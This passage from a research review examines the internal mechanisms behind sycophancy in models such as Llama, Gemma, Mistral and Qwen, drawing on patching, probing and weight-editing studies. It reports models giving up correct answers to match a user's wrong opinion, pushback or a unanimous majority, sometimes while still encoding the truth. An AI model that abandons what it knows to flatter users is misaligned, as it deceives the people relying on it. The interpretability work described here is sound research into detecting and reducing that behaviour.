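Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, did both. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU questions from science, medicine and engineering. The user gives no biography and says, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". Each prompt ends with the beginning of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is a letter. The researchers took their readings at the prompt's last token.

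To select questions the model knew, the researchers kept only those it answered correctly in the plain run and for which it still chose the correct content when they rearranged the options' letters or texts. On 32.8% of these questions, at least one of the three wrong options made Llama give up its answer when the user named it. For each such question, the researchers used the wrong option that moved the model most.

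Their main control leaves out the user's opinion. Suppose Canberra is option D and Sydney is option B. In the pressured run, the user names B and the model changes its answer from D to B. In the label-swapped run, the researchers exchange the two cities' letters but leave the names in place. The model again changes from D to B, this time correctly, because B now stands for Canberra. Anything that happens in both runs could be part of the ordinary process of choosing a letter, but effects unique to the pressured run must come from the opinion.

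For each layer, the researchers copied the vector at the last token from the plain run into the pressured run and, separately, into the label-swapped run. They measured the gap between two logits, here D minus B, and how far the patch restored it:

recovery = (patched gap − unpatched gap) / (plain gap − unpatched gap)

If the gap is 3 in the plain run and −1 in the pressured run, a patch that raises the pressured run's gap to 0 has a recovery of (0 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.25. A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restored the plain run's preference.

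In Llama's label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the pressured run, it began to rise at about layer 12. So between layers 12 and 16, the last token contains information from the user's opinion that affects the answer, even though the model has not yet chosen a letter. The logit lens shows only the later step, the choice of letter. It gives all four letters a probability near 25% through layer 16. After that, the probability of the correct letter rises in the plain run, and the probability of the user's letter rises in the pressured run.

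This also answers the main doubt about Wang's curve. On questions that Llama knew and then got wrong under pressure, the correct letter and the user's letter still separate only when the model chooses one, and the user's letter is the one that rises. The average could still hide a few questions on which the correct letter briefly led, but resistance to the user can't explain the result, because these data include only questions on which Llama gave in.

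Llama began choosing a letter at layer 17, Mistral at layer 18 and Gemma at layer 28. The Llama and Gemma layers match those at which Joswin and colleagues saw the answer turn towards the physician's letter. They defined the turn as the first layer from which the hinted letter stays at least 5 percentage points more probable than the correct one. Chen and colleagues found the same layers with no opinion in the prompt, so these are probably just the layers at which the models choose a letter in this format. Joswin and colleagues also inferred from the lens that a hint has no measurable effect before the turn, but the patching results show that an opinion can affect the computation before the lens shows any difference.

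### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues then patched Llama's 1,024 attention heads one at a time. From layer 17 on, the heads with large effects in the label-swapped run also had large effects in the pressured run, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two runs. Before layer 17, the correlation was 0.26, and some heads had a large effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. The researchers call the ten strongest early heads "opinion heads" and the ten strongest late heads "answer retrieval heads".

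To see what these heads contribute, the researchers trained answer probes on each head's output at the last token. One set learned to predict the correct letter, and another the wrong letter used as the user's opinion. They trained and tested both sets separately on plain and pressured runs.

| | Plain run | Pressured run |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads | neither letter strongly readable | user's letter readable, correct letter not strongly |
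| Answer retrieval heads | correct letter readable | user's letter readable |

The probes for the pressured run were trained on pressured runs, so they avoid the main weakness of Joswin and colleagues' probes. However, they covered only selected heads, and only the ten directions in which each head's output varied most. A weak result for the correct letter would also be hard to interpret. Because the user is always wrong, a probe that detects only the user's letter can reach one-third accuracy, rather than one-quarter, by excluding that letter and choosing at random from the rest.

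Disabling a small set of opinion heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy and only slightly lowered its accuracy in the plain run. Setting the output of a single head to zero raised accuracy in the pressured run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered it in the plain run by at most 6. Replacing the outputs of four heads with those from the plain run reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%, in a sample chosen to include only sycophantic answers.

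The other two models, Mistral and Gemma, spread the user's opinion over more heads. Replacing ten heads reduced sycophancy to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Disabling any one head raised accuracy under pressure by at most 16 points in Mistral and 18 in Gemma.

Disabling a few opinion heads brings back the correct answer without importing anything from the plain run, but this doesn't show that the correct letter had reached the last token and was then overruled. The opinion heads act before the model chooses an answer, and without them the later heads fetch the correct letter, as they do in the plain run. The result fits a version of non-retrieval in which the opinion redirects the search but leaves the model able to find the right answer. It also counts against the idea that the opinion erases the model's knowledge, at least on these questions.

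### A pointer to the user's answer

To test whether the opinion heads merely copy the letter B from the user's sentence, Chen and colleagues used three other kinds of prompt. In the first, the model answers trivia questions without any options. In the second, it answers correctly, and then the user rejects the answer and proposes another. In the third, the user describes the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". In each case, eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as with letters, and the effects of all the early heads correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. None of the ten opinion heads met the tests for an induction head, a common type of head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next.

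Another test checked whether the heads transmit the answer itself or something closer to "the one the user named", by copying a head's output between two unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion. If the output encodes "Sydney", copying it into a question about chemistry should make "Sydney" more probable there. If it only points to part of the original prompt, it should have little effect in the new one. Outputs from answer retrieval heads strongly raised the probability of the transferred answer, while those from opinion heads had about one fifth of that effect.

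Chen and colleagues conclude that the opinion heads mainly carry a pointer that later layers resolve. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an early head's output passes through more layers before it can affect the answer, which could account for some of the difference. But a pointer would explain why the logit lens shows nothing at layers 12 to 16, since the output step would have no letter or word to decode. It would also mean that the first information to arrive is not a judgement that Sydney is true. Later layers could still come to represent Sydney as true, so this does not rule out relabelling.

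The same mechanism exists before a model is trained as an assistant. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version, using the bare statement "The answer is (B)" because a base model has no fixed convention for who "I" refers to. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both. The chat model's strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the chat model as in the base model (0.116 against 0.051 on the recovery scale), while the late heads' effects were nearly identical. Further training thus seems to amplify the influence of an answer stated in the prompt without changing how the model chooses a letter. Yao and colleagues also found that base models already defer to stated answers.

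### Pushback uses different heads

When the user says only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they offer no alternative answer. Llama then abandoned a correct answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. Gemma had too few such cases to study further.

Chen and colleagues compared the last token before Llama's first answer with the last token before its second. Only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion, and the correlation between the heads' effects fell to 0.27. Some heads made a change of answer less likely when the user proposed an alternative but more likely under pushback. In the second round, the outputs of several of these heads strongly encoded the correct letter, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress it.

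This is the closest thing in the study to overruling, since these heads appear to encode the correct answer while helping to remove it. But the correct letter is also the one the model gave a turn earlier, which is still in the conversation, so the heads could be encoding the model's previous answer without any information about whether it was right. Researchers could test this by writing a wrong first answer into the conversation and checking whether the heads then encode that letter or the correct one.

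Pushback and a stated opinion are different cues, so results for one may not carry over to the other. Genadi and colleagues used only pushback to locate their most useful attention heads in Gemma-3-4B, and a stated opinion may act through different heads.

### Persuasive passages

A user may also argue for a wrong answer. Sun, Kong and colleagues studied this in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of the Llama model above, and chat versions of Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-4B. The user asks a question, then in the next message makes a logical, emotional or credibility-based case for a wrong answer and lists four options. The cue is therefore a stated opinion with an argument and no biography. Although a system message told the models to put accuracy before agreement, Llama switched to the promoted answer in 42.5% of the cases it had answered correctly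 without the argument.

The researchers took cases where the argument had changed the answer and patched in components from a neutral run. In Llama, restoring one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47 percentage points. The next best head raised it by 12, and the MLPs contributed much less. The other models also depended on one or two heads, in layer 29 of Gemma, layer 18 of OLMo and layer 24 of Qwen.

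These heads select an answer by copying it. In Llama, the head's outputs form four clusters, one for each letter, and successful persuasion moves an output from the correct letter's cluster to the promoted letter's. It does this mainly by changing the head's attention pattern, which is how much the head draws from each earlier token. Restoring only that pattern recovered 42 of the 47 points.

A head determines this pattern by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. Sun and colleagues found a single direction in the options' vectors that largely determined which option received the most attention. They traced changes along this direction to earlier heads that attend to the persuasive passage, including the name of the promoted answer. To test these heads, they replaced the name in copies of the passages with a phrase such as "a person". They then ran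 Llama on the original passages, but replaced the outputs of eight earlier heads at the options' tokens with those from the edited copies. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 38 points.

So in this study the user's influence travels through the answer options, whereas Chen and colleagues found it at the last token. Prompt order can explain some of the difference, since a passage placed before the options can change their vectors but an opinion stated after them cannot. In Chen and colleagues' two-turn test, the opinion came after the options and mostly the same heads still carried it, so its influence must have reached the last token without changing the options' vectors.

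Both routes may operate when the opinion comes first. Chen and colleagues patched only the last token, so they would have missed changes at the options. Sun and colleagues use an approximation in which the last token affects how sharply the head distinguishes between the options but not which one it favours, so it cannot capture an opinion that acts through the last token. The two studies agree closely on the final step, in which heads in layer 17 of both Llama models retrieve whichever answer the earlier computation most favoured.

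Sun and colleagues also trained probes at the options' tokens after successful persuasion. The probes could still separate the correct option from the promoted one. They could have done this just by detecting which option the user argued for, so the result doesn't establish that knowledge of the truth survived. Comparing the correct option with the two wrong options that nobody promoted would be a better test.

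The same ambiguity affects their remedy, a small trained change to the keys of the answer-selecting heads. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across the four models and preserved at least 95% of correct decisions on neutral prompts. The change may help the heads identify the right answer, or it may reduce the weight they give to whichever answer the user promotes.

### Can one weight matrix explain it?

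These studies mostly point to attention heads. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, instead traces sycophancy to a single weight matrix in an MLP. A weight matrix is a grid of learned numbers that transforms one vector into another. It can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions. Each pair has a strength, called a singular value, and the strongest pairs make up the matrix's dominant subspace. Weakening this subspace in one matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of eleven chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The edit failed in the other model, Mistral-7B. Strengthening the subspace raised sycophancy on otherwise neutral inputs by 18 points.

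In a companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël chooses the layer from the weights alone, before testing any behaviour, and measures sycophancy by how often a model takes the user's side in a forced choice. Strong edits also damaged other abilities, so a model might agree less only because it processes the prompt less well. Damage can't be the whole explanation in Gemma-4-E2B, though, because the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning in that model.

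An MLP cannot retrieve the user's answer from earlier in the prompt, so it depends on attention heads to copy it forward. The two kinds of finding would be compatible if heads copy the answer and an MLP strengthens its effect. In that case, however, one might expect Sun and colleagues to have found a larger effect from patching MLPs.

However, the methods measure different things. Patching replaces only what differs between two runs of the same question, whereas editing a weight matrix changes what the MLP does with every input. Suppose an MLP makes a model more willing to accept whatever a prompt asserts, equally in the plain and pressured runs. Patching its output would change nothing, but weakening it could greatly reduce sycophancy. A successful edit therefore shows that the matrix matters for the behaviour, but not that the user's answer becomes the leading answer in that layer.

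Other results make it less likely that the answer generally turns towards the user's at a single location. Pandey gave Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than any of Noël's, prompts with wrong user claims and disabled 16 MLPs one at a time. Some of the MLPs were found to support the detection of the user's error, while others promoted agreement. When Genadi and colleagues steered several MLPs of Gemma-3-4B at once to counter its response to pushback, the output often became repetitive or incoherent. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) identifies individual entries in Llama-3.1-8B's activity that are associated with sycophancy and finds them concentrated at several places in the middle and later layers. It cautions that the number of such entries doesn't measure their causal effect.

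Chen and colleagues found the same two steps in Mistral as in Llama and Gemma. An opinion arrives first, and then the model chooses a letter. A different order of steps at the last token is therefore probably not why Mistral is an exception to Noël's edit.

### Why "early" and "late" can both be right

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the closely related Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues refer to a layer 32 in a 32-layer model, so they number layers from 1. Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues number them from 0. The table uses each paper's own numbers, so Wang's layers 16 to 19 correspond to layers 15 to 18 in the other two studies.

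| Study | Cue | Method | Token position | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | user's wrong opinion, before the question | logit lens, decision score | just before the answer | 16–19 |
| Wang and colleagues | same | divergence between lens outputs | just before the answer | peak given as about 23 and as 32 |
| Joswin and colleagues | physician's wrong hint, after the options | logit lens | last prompt token | 17 |
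| Chen and colleagues | none, letters swapped | patching the residual stream | last prompt token | from 17 |
| Chen and colleagues | user's wrong opinion | logit lens | last prompt token | from 17 |
| Chen and colleagues | user's wrong opinion | patching the residual stream | last prompt token | from about 12 |
| Chen and colleagues | pushback | patching single heads | last token before the second answer | some heads before 17 |
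| Sun and colleagues (Llama-3-8B) | argument for a wrong answer, before the options | patching single heads | last prompt token | 17 |

The late results show when the output step can read a letter, while the early result shows when the opinion begins to influence the last token. At layer 14, for example, the lens gives four letters nearly equal scores, but patching there can already move the final answer back towards the correct one. Neither method shows when the model first registers the opinion. Information about the opinion is present at the user's own words from the first layers, and attention heads later bring it to the last token.

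The layer numbers apply only to these models. Gemma-2-9B doesn't choose a letter until layer 28 of 42, so a reading at layer 17 coincides with the choice in Llama but precedes it in Gemma. Multiple-choice letters may also make the turn look later than in ordinary conversation, because a model answering "D" has to work out both which city is right and which letter belongs to it, and the lens tracks only the letter. Halawi's models chose among words such as "positive" and "negative", which could be one reason the right label was ahead in the middle layers of GPT-J. If the geography teacher asks without listing options, "Canberra" might likewise become readable sooner than a letter would.

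If a probe finds no correct letter at Llama's last token before layer 17 in a pressured run, the user's opinion isn't necessarily the cause, because no letter is readable there in the plain run either. A fair test needs probes trained on pressured runs from layer 17 on, or readings from other positions, such as the options themselves.

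## Can the correct answer still be read while the model agrees?

Three studies from 2026 seem to give incompatible answers. Pandey concludes that models register a user's error and agree anyway. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a probe to read the correct answer and found that when the model was under strong pressure, the probe indicated a wrong answer on almost every question. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou found that models that had given in to a wrong majority often still represented a fact that leads to the correct answer.

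The researchers all read the last token of the prompt. Pandey looked there for a sign that the user's claim is wrong, Kumarappan and Mujoo for the letter of the correct option, and Ni and Zou for an intermediate fact that nobody in the conversation mentions.

### A signal that the user is wrong

In Pandey's prompts, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The prompts contain no other information about the user. A separate set of prompts, about different facts, contains plain statements for the model to judge true or false. For each attention head, Pandey averaged the output at the last prompt token separately for wrong and right claims, then measured the length of the difference between the two averages. Pandey ranked the heads by this length and made a second ranking from the true and false statements.

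The rankings overlap heavily. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 are the same in both rankings, whereas about one would match by chance (15 × 15 / 208 = 1.1). Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranges from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap fell to 5 of 15 when Pandey replaced the true-false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness.

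A large difference shows that a head responds to whether a claim is right, but not that it responds in the same way in both tasks or affects the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the outputs of the top heads change in similar directions in the two tasks (a mean cosine of 0.81). In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean is 0.44, and some heads change in opposite directions. When Pandey ranked Llama's heads by the effect of patching them, only 3 of the top 15 were the same for both tasks, which is well above chance but far below the 21 of 32 in the original ranking.

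Pandey then set the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's rate of agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on true-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore help Gemma avoid agreeing with wrong claims, but it can judge plain statements without them. If the heads carry a general signal that a statement is false, losing it should hurt both tasks. Gemma may have other ways to judge whether a statement is true. Zeroing the heads may also have made it more likely to say "yes" to anything, which would raise agreement without removing any information about the error.

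The effect also differs between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong claim in the test set, and silencing its shared heads lowered that rate by 61 percentage points, so these heads seem to have helped produce the agreement. Its true-false accuracy was at chance (50%) both before and after silencing, so it had little room to fall. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy in larger models.

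### Did the model give in on these prompts?

Pandey ranked the heads and trained the probes on all prompts with wrong claims, whether or not the model agreed with them, and mostly it did not. In tests of how often models agreed with wrong claims, Phi-4 did so 1% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B 3.5% and Gemma-2-2B about 30%. So in these models, comparing wrong claims with right ones largely means comparing prompts where the model is about to say "no" with prompts where it is about to say "yes".

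A probe could reach a high AUROC without detecting whether a claim is right on the prompts where the model gave in. Suppose a model agrees with every right claim and with a share s of the wrong ones, and the probe detects only whether the model is about to say "yes" or "no". The probe ranks a wrong claim below the right ones when the model is about to reject it, and ties it with them otherwise. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 1 − s/2, which is 0.86 for Gemma-2-2B (s = 0.28) and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B.

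The direction Pandey found resembles a signal for whether the model is about to say "yes" or "no". When Pandey applied Gemma's output step to it, one end favoured words such as "none" and "nothing", and the other favoured "yep" and "agreed". Pandey argues that the direction represents more than agreement, because contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, produce a nearly perpendicular direction in the same heads. But Gemma-2-2B agreed with over 90% of such opinions and Qwen3-8B with all of them. Since these models gave almost no "no" answers to compare with their "yes" answers, the opinion prompts can't reveal a direction that separates the two.

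Only one of Pandey's analyses separates the wrong claims a model accepted from those it rejected. It uses the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favours the correct response, then subtracts the average for accepted claims from the average for rejected ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaks at 20.1 in layer 19 and falls to 8.9 by the last layer. Mistral-7B shows a similar peak, while in Llama-3.1-70B the difference is largest at the last layer. Pandey interprets the peaks as the model first computing the correct answer and then overriding it.

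The difference between rejected and accepted claims can't show that the model favours the correct response in the middle layers and later overrules it. Suppose rejected claims score +16 in the middle and +5 at the end, while accepted claims score −4 throughout. The difference falls from 20 to 9, much as in Gemma, but the model doesn't favour the correct response on accepted claims at any layer. Testing for overruling requires the curve for accepted claims alone.

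Qwen3-8B comes closest to a direct test because it agreed with everything. If it also did so on the prompts used to train its probe, the probe couldn't rely on the model's answer and had to find some other difference between right and wrong claims. The probe scored 0.85 on plain true and false statements, although the model's own judgements of such statements were no better than guessing. Some information about the error was therefore present even though it didn't determine the output. The probe may have detected only a less confident "yes" after a wrong claim. The result also comes from one model, and agreeing with a wrong claim counts as sycophancy here even if the model would have got the question wrong on its own.

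### What the comparison leaves out

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. Both kinds of prompt in Pandey's comparison contain an opinion, so the subtraction cancels whatever a head does in response to any opinion. A head that carries a pointer to the user's answer would do so whether the answer is right or wrong, so it would rank low. Chen and colleagues found the heads that bring in the opinion because they compared prompts with and without one. The objection doesn't affect the finding of an error signal, but it undermines the claim that sycophancy and false statements share a circuit. They may share only the check on whether a claim is right.

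Genadi and colleagues found little overlap between sycophancy and truth directions. Pandey attributes this to the format of their prompts, but a difference in what the two directions represent explains it at least as well. The sycophancy probe contrasts cases where the model gives in to pushback with cases where it resists. The user is wrong in both, so a direction for "the user is wrong" would not distinguish them.

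Truth probes largely failed on sycophantic answers in the tests by Ying and colleagues, and the prompts are a more likely reason than the one Pandey gives. Both of Pandey's tasks ask the model for a verdict on a claim in the prompt, so a probe for the coming verdict could transfer between them. In Ying and colleagues' data, the model agrees with the expert in every case, so a probe could not succeed this way. Pandey's explanation is that a probe trained on the full residual stream picks up details of its own task, while a difference of means keeps only what the tasks share. But Pandey's successful probe was itself a logistic regression on the full residual stream, and Ying and colleagues' difference-of-means probe failed too.

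The error signal also survives training that reduces sycophancy. Pandey trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply corrected a user who was wrong or agreed with one who was right. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 28% to 2%, while the probe's score on plain statements fell only from 0.844 to 0.836. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement fell from 52% to 28% on the prompts used for this test, and the score fell from 0.674 to 0.648. Training on shuffled preferences changed the scores by at most 0.002. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which share base weights, agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

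These results suggest that training can change whether a model goes along with an error without much changing how it detects one. This is expected if the model learns to correct users who are wrong and still agree with those who are right, since it needs to tell them apart. But finding the signal in a model that now rejects almost every wrong claim is not evidence that the signal was present when the earlier model accepted one.

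### A correct-answer probe that scores below chance

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 MMLU questions from history, government and philosophy. They kept only questions where the model gave the correct letter a probability above 0.8 without pressure. In most pressured runs, three other language models argued for the same wrong answer. Their arguments appeared in the user's message, in turns marked as Llama's own replies, or as the output of a software tool. In another condition, a lone user with no biography insisted on the wrong letter. Every prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so the next token would be a letter.

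For each layer, the researchers trained an answer probe on the last token of the plain runs and applied it unchanged to the pressured runs. The table gives its accuracy at layer 32, the final layer.

| Pressure | Answers flipped | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three anonymous arguments, deliberately weak | 10.25% | 0.885 |
| Three anonymous arguments, persuasive | 35.75% | 0.630 |
| One insistent user | 44.00% | 0.355 |
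| Three named models in the user's message, persuasive | 75.75% | 0.188 |
| Three anonymous arguments, persuasive, plus a line saying all agree | 81.00% | 0.183 |
| Three models' arguments as the model's own replies, persuasive | 97.75% | 0.015 |
| Three models' arguments as tool output, persuasive | 98.00% | 0.008 |
| Three models' arguments as tool output, deliberately weak | 99.75% | 0.005 |

Weak arguments work best in the last condition partly because about 17% of the persuasive arguments supported the correct answer by mistake, compared with 2% of the weak ones. On questions without this mistake, the persuasive arguments also flipped every answer when they appeared as tool output.

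With four options, a probe that reads pure noise should be right about a quarter of the time. Suppose pressure leaves the correct letter intact on a share i of the questions, scrambles the activity on a share n, and replaces the correct letter with another on the rest. Then

accuracy = i + n/4

An accuracy of 0.005 means that n, the scrambled share, can be at most 0.02, so the activity must consistently indicate an incorrect letter on at least 98% of the questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo call this substitution. The result for the insistent user is ambiguous, because an accuracy of 0.355 could mean that 35.5% of the answers are intact and the rest replaced, or that 14% are intact and 86% scrambled (0.14 + 0.86/4 = 0.355).

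The insistent user also names the correct letter, telling the model that it is wrong if it thinks the answer is, say, D. A readout that finds D could therefore have found it in the prompt. The denial may also push the model towards options nobody proposed. About a fifth of answers seem to have gone to such options, since 44% flipped and 35.5% were still read as correct. The share was under 3% when three anonymous peers made weak arguments and claimed to agree.

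The column of flipped answers is based on the model's activity at layer 25, not on the letters it wrote. The researchers used a projection that separates the letters and found the average activity for each correct letter in the plain runs. They counted an answer as flipped if the activity under pressure was closer to the average for the named wrong letter than to the average for the correct one. Both columns are therefore readouts of late-layer activity at the same token, so their close relationship is not independent evidence that the probe tracks the model's behaviour.

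The count was also unreliable when the researchers dropped the closing phrase and read the model just before its reply. Using averages from 400 plain runs, they classed 8% of answers as flipped, even though all four peers in that test argued for the correct answer. Using averages from 2,000 plain runs, they classed 38.5% as flipped.

### Reading the next letter

Like the answer probes of Joswin and colleagues, these probes may have learned to read the letter the model is about to give. The closing phrase makes this especially likely, because by the final layer the vector mainly serves to produce that letter. Sun and colleagues found no clear grouping by option at the last token of Llama-3-8B until an attention head in layer 17 copied an option there. After that, the token's vector carries the model's choice.

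Ni and Zou ran a control for this problem in which a coordinator told the model which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. A readout at the position where the model states the letter ranked the model's own answer first in 0 of 1,000 cases, even though that answer was known to differ from the reported one. The readout may have detected only the letter about to be stated, or the instruction may have kept the model from working out its own answer again. In either case, failing to find the correct letter at that position can't show that the model was persuaded. Below-chance accuracy shows that another letter has replaced the correct one at the last token, but not that the correct answer is gone from the rest of the model.

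Patching supports this reading. Kumarappan and Mujoo copied the last token's vector from the plain run into the run where the user's message named three models. Pressure had lowered the probability of the correct letter by 0.764 on average. Patching restored none of this at layers 10 to 12, 0.289 at layer 14, and 0.668 at layer 16. From layer 18 on, it restored about 97% of the loss, though by then the patch largely copies the plain run's answer. Patching the components of individual layers showed that attention heads caused nearly all of the effect. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, recovery occurred in the same window, layers 14 to 18.

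The gains at layers 14 and 16 are more informative because they come before Llama's answer letter is determined. Once the patch removes the peers' influence from the last token, later layers can still retrieve the correct answer from elsewhere in the pressured prompt. The question and its options come before the peers' arguments in these prompts, so the vectors for the question and options should be the same in the plain and pressured runs. The pressure changed what reached the last token without changing the information at those earlier positions that is needed for the correct answer.

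If the last token still encodes the correct letter along with the wrong one, weakening the wrong one should make the correct one more likely. Kumarappan and Mujoo tried this at layer 19 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector down into many simpler features. They reset the 100 features that pressure changed most to their average values in runs without pressure. The wrong letter's probability fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the correct letter's rose by only 3.5. The researchers report that the other two options took the rest, which would be about 9 points each. When they instead subtracted the average effect of pressure at layer 25, the correct letter gained about as much as each of the other two. Neither result suggests a hidden preference for the correct letter. But average values contain no information about a particular question, so resetting features to them may also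 have erased any remaining preference.

Further training doesn't seem to cause this effect either. On questions that both versions of a model answered confidently, base models gave way at least as often as their chat versions in 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families. Further training helped Qwen2.5-7B the most. When the arguments appeared as the model's own replies, its base version gave way on 92% of questions and its chat version on 38%.

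### A fact nobody mentions

Ni and Zou avoided the problem of the upcoming answer letter by looking for something the model wasn't about to write. Their statements take two steps to complete. For "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located is", a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. Spain, which Ni and Zou call the bridge, appears nowhere in the conversation. The model completes the statement once alone and again after three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The cue is therefore a unanimous majority rather than a user's opinion or biography.

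The researchers kept only facts for which the model could complete each step and the whole statement, which left 3% to 9% of the collection, depending on the model. They also required the model's first answer in the conversation to be correct, and took their main measurement only where the model then switched to the peers' answer. These cases meet the strict definition of giving in, unlike many of Pandey's prompts.

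To read the bridge, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Unlike the logit lens, it first converts the vector h at layer ℓ into the last layer's format:

converted vector = J × h, where J is the average of ∂(last layer)/∂(layer ℓ)

The matrix J records how a small change in each entry at layer ℓ tends to change each entry at the last layer. If raising entry 3 at layer ℓ usually raises entry 7 at the last layer, the J-lens moves that information to entry 7 before applying the output step. The researchers computed J by averaging over ordinary text, not the debates.

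A layer scores 1 if the bridge is among the lens's top 100 tokens and 0 otherwise. The researchers subtract the same score for an unrelated control entity, then average the differences over layers they chose before seeing the test data. They used eight layers in Qwen3.5-4B, so if Spain made the top 100 in seven of them and the control country in one, the score would be (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75.

| Model | Layers read | Gave in | Bridge, J-lens | Bridge, logit lens | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge, J-lens, first answer hidden |
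|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–23 of 32 | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

The bridge scores cover only cases in which the model gave in. Qwen3.5-4B's 0.85 comes from just 54 such cases, and their bridges were already easier to read before the peers spoke. To allow for this, the researchers also compared each question with a run in which the peers gave the correct answer. By this comparison, Qwen3.5-4B kept 89% of its bridge score when it gave in, Qwen3.6-27B kept 52%, Gemma 28% and Llama 6%.

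The church example is unusual because, in three of the four models, no agent gave in on questions about capitals. Nearly all the results come from questions about people's birthplaces and universities, so they may not apply to a fact as familiar as the capital of Australia.

The last two columns address the possibility that the model works back to Spain from its first answer, "Madrid", which remains in the conversation. Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)" and repeated the test. The bridge was still readable in all four models, including Llama, where it had almost vanished. It was also readable when the model hadn't answered before the peers spoke, with scores from 0.21 to 0.50. The models can therefore compute the bridge from the question while giving the majority's answer.

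Hiding the first answer also changed how often models gave in, most of all in Qwen3.5-4B, so the two sets of scores cover partly different questions. On questions where the model gave in whether or not the first answer was visible, hiding it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 0.44 and raised Llama's by 0.23. Part of the lens's result for Qwen3.5-4B therefore depended on the first answer being visible.

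A model can retain the fact even when the score is low. When a coordinator told the models to state a particular wrong bridge whatever they believed, the original bridge scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the others. A model doesn't need to work out the answer when it has been told what to write. This control also makes it less likely that the question's wording brings up the bridge automatically, because the prompt mentioned the same church.

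Being able to read Spain doesn't show that Madrid can be read too, or that the model considers Madrid correct. The trace is also faint. When only the top 10 tokens are counted instead of the top 100, the score is 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 in the other models. Models that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer, with scores of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.16 and 0.21 in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma. The original bridge may therefore be one of several ideas active at once, rather than a settled view that the model doesn't express.

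Ni and Zou tested whether the bridge can still affect the answer by strengthening its J-lens direction in models that had given in. The original answer became the most likely one in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. These figures are for the strength that worked best, which Ni and Zou picked after seeing the results. Strengthening the bridge had no effect in Gemma and Llama, although strengthening the answer itself worked in all four models. So the step from the bridge to the correct answer remains usable, at least in the Qwen models.

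### What stays readable, and where

The table collects readouts from models that agreed with wrong claims. For Pandey, it lists only Qwen3-8B, the one model that agreed with every wrong claim in the test set.

| Target | Token and layer | Pressure | Study and model | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the user's claim is wrong | last prompt token, layer 30 of 36 | stated opinion | Pandey, Qwen3-8B | probably |
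| Whether the model changed its own answer | the answer's tokens, layer 33 of 80 | expert biography and stated opinion | Ying and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | yes, with a probe trained on such cases |
| Correct letter | last prompt token, layer 32 of 32 | user's insistence or unanimous peers | Kumarappan and Mujoo, Llama-3.1-8B | the named letter replaces it under strong peer pressure |
| Correct letter | last prompt token, after layer 28 of 42 | physician's hint | Joswin and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | no, the probe gives another letter |
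| Correct letter | last prompt token, opinion heads before layer 17 | stated opinion | Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | not strongly |
| Correct letter | last token before the second answer, some heads before layer 17 | pushback | Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | yes, but it is also the model's earlier answer |
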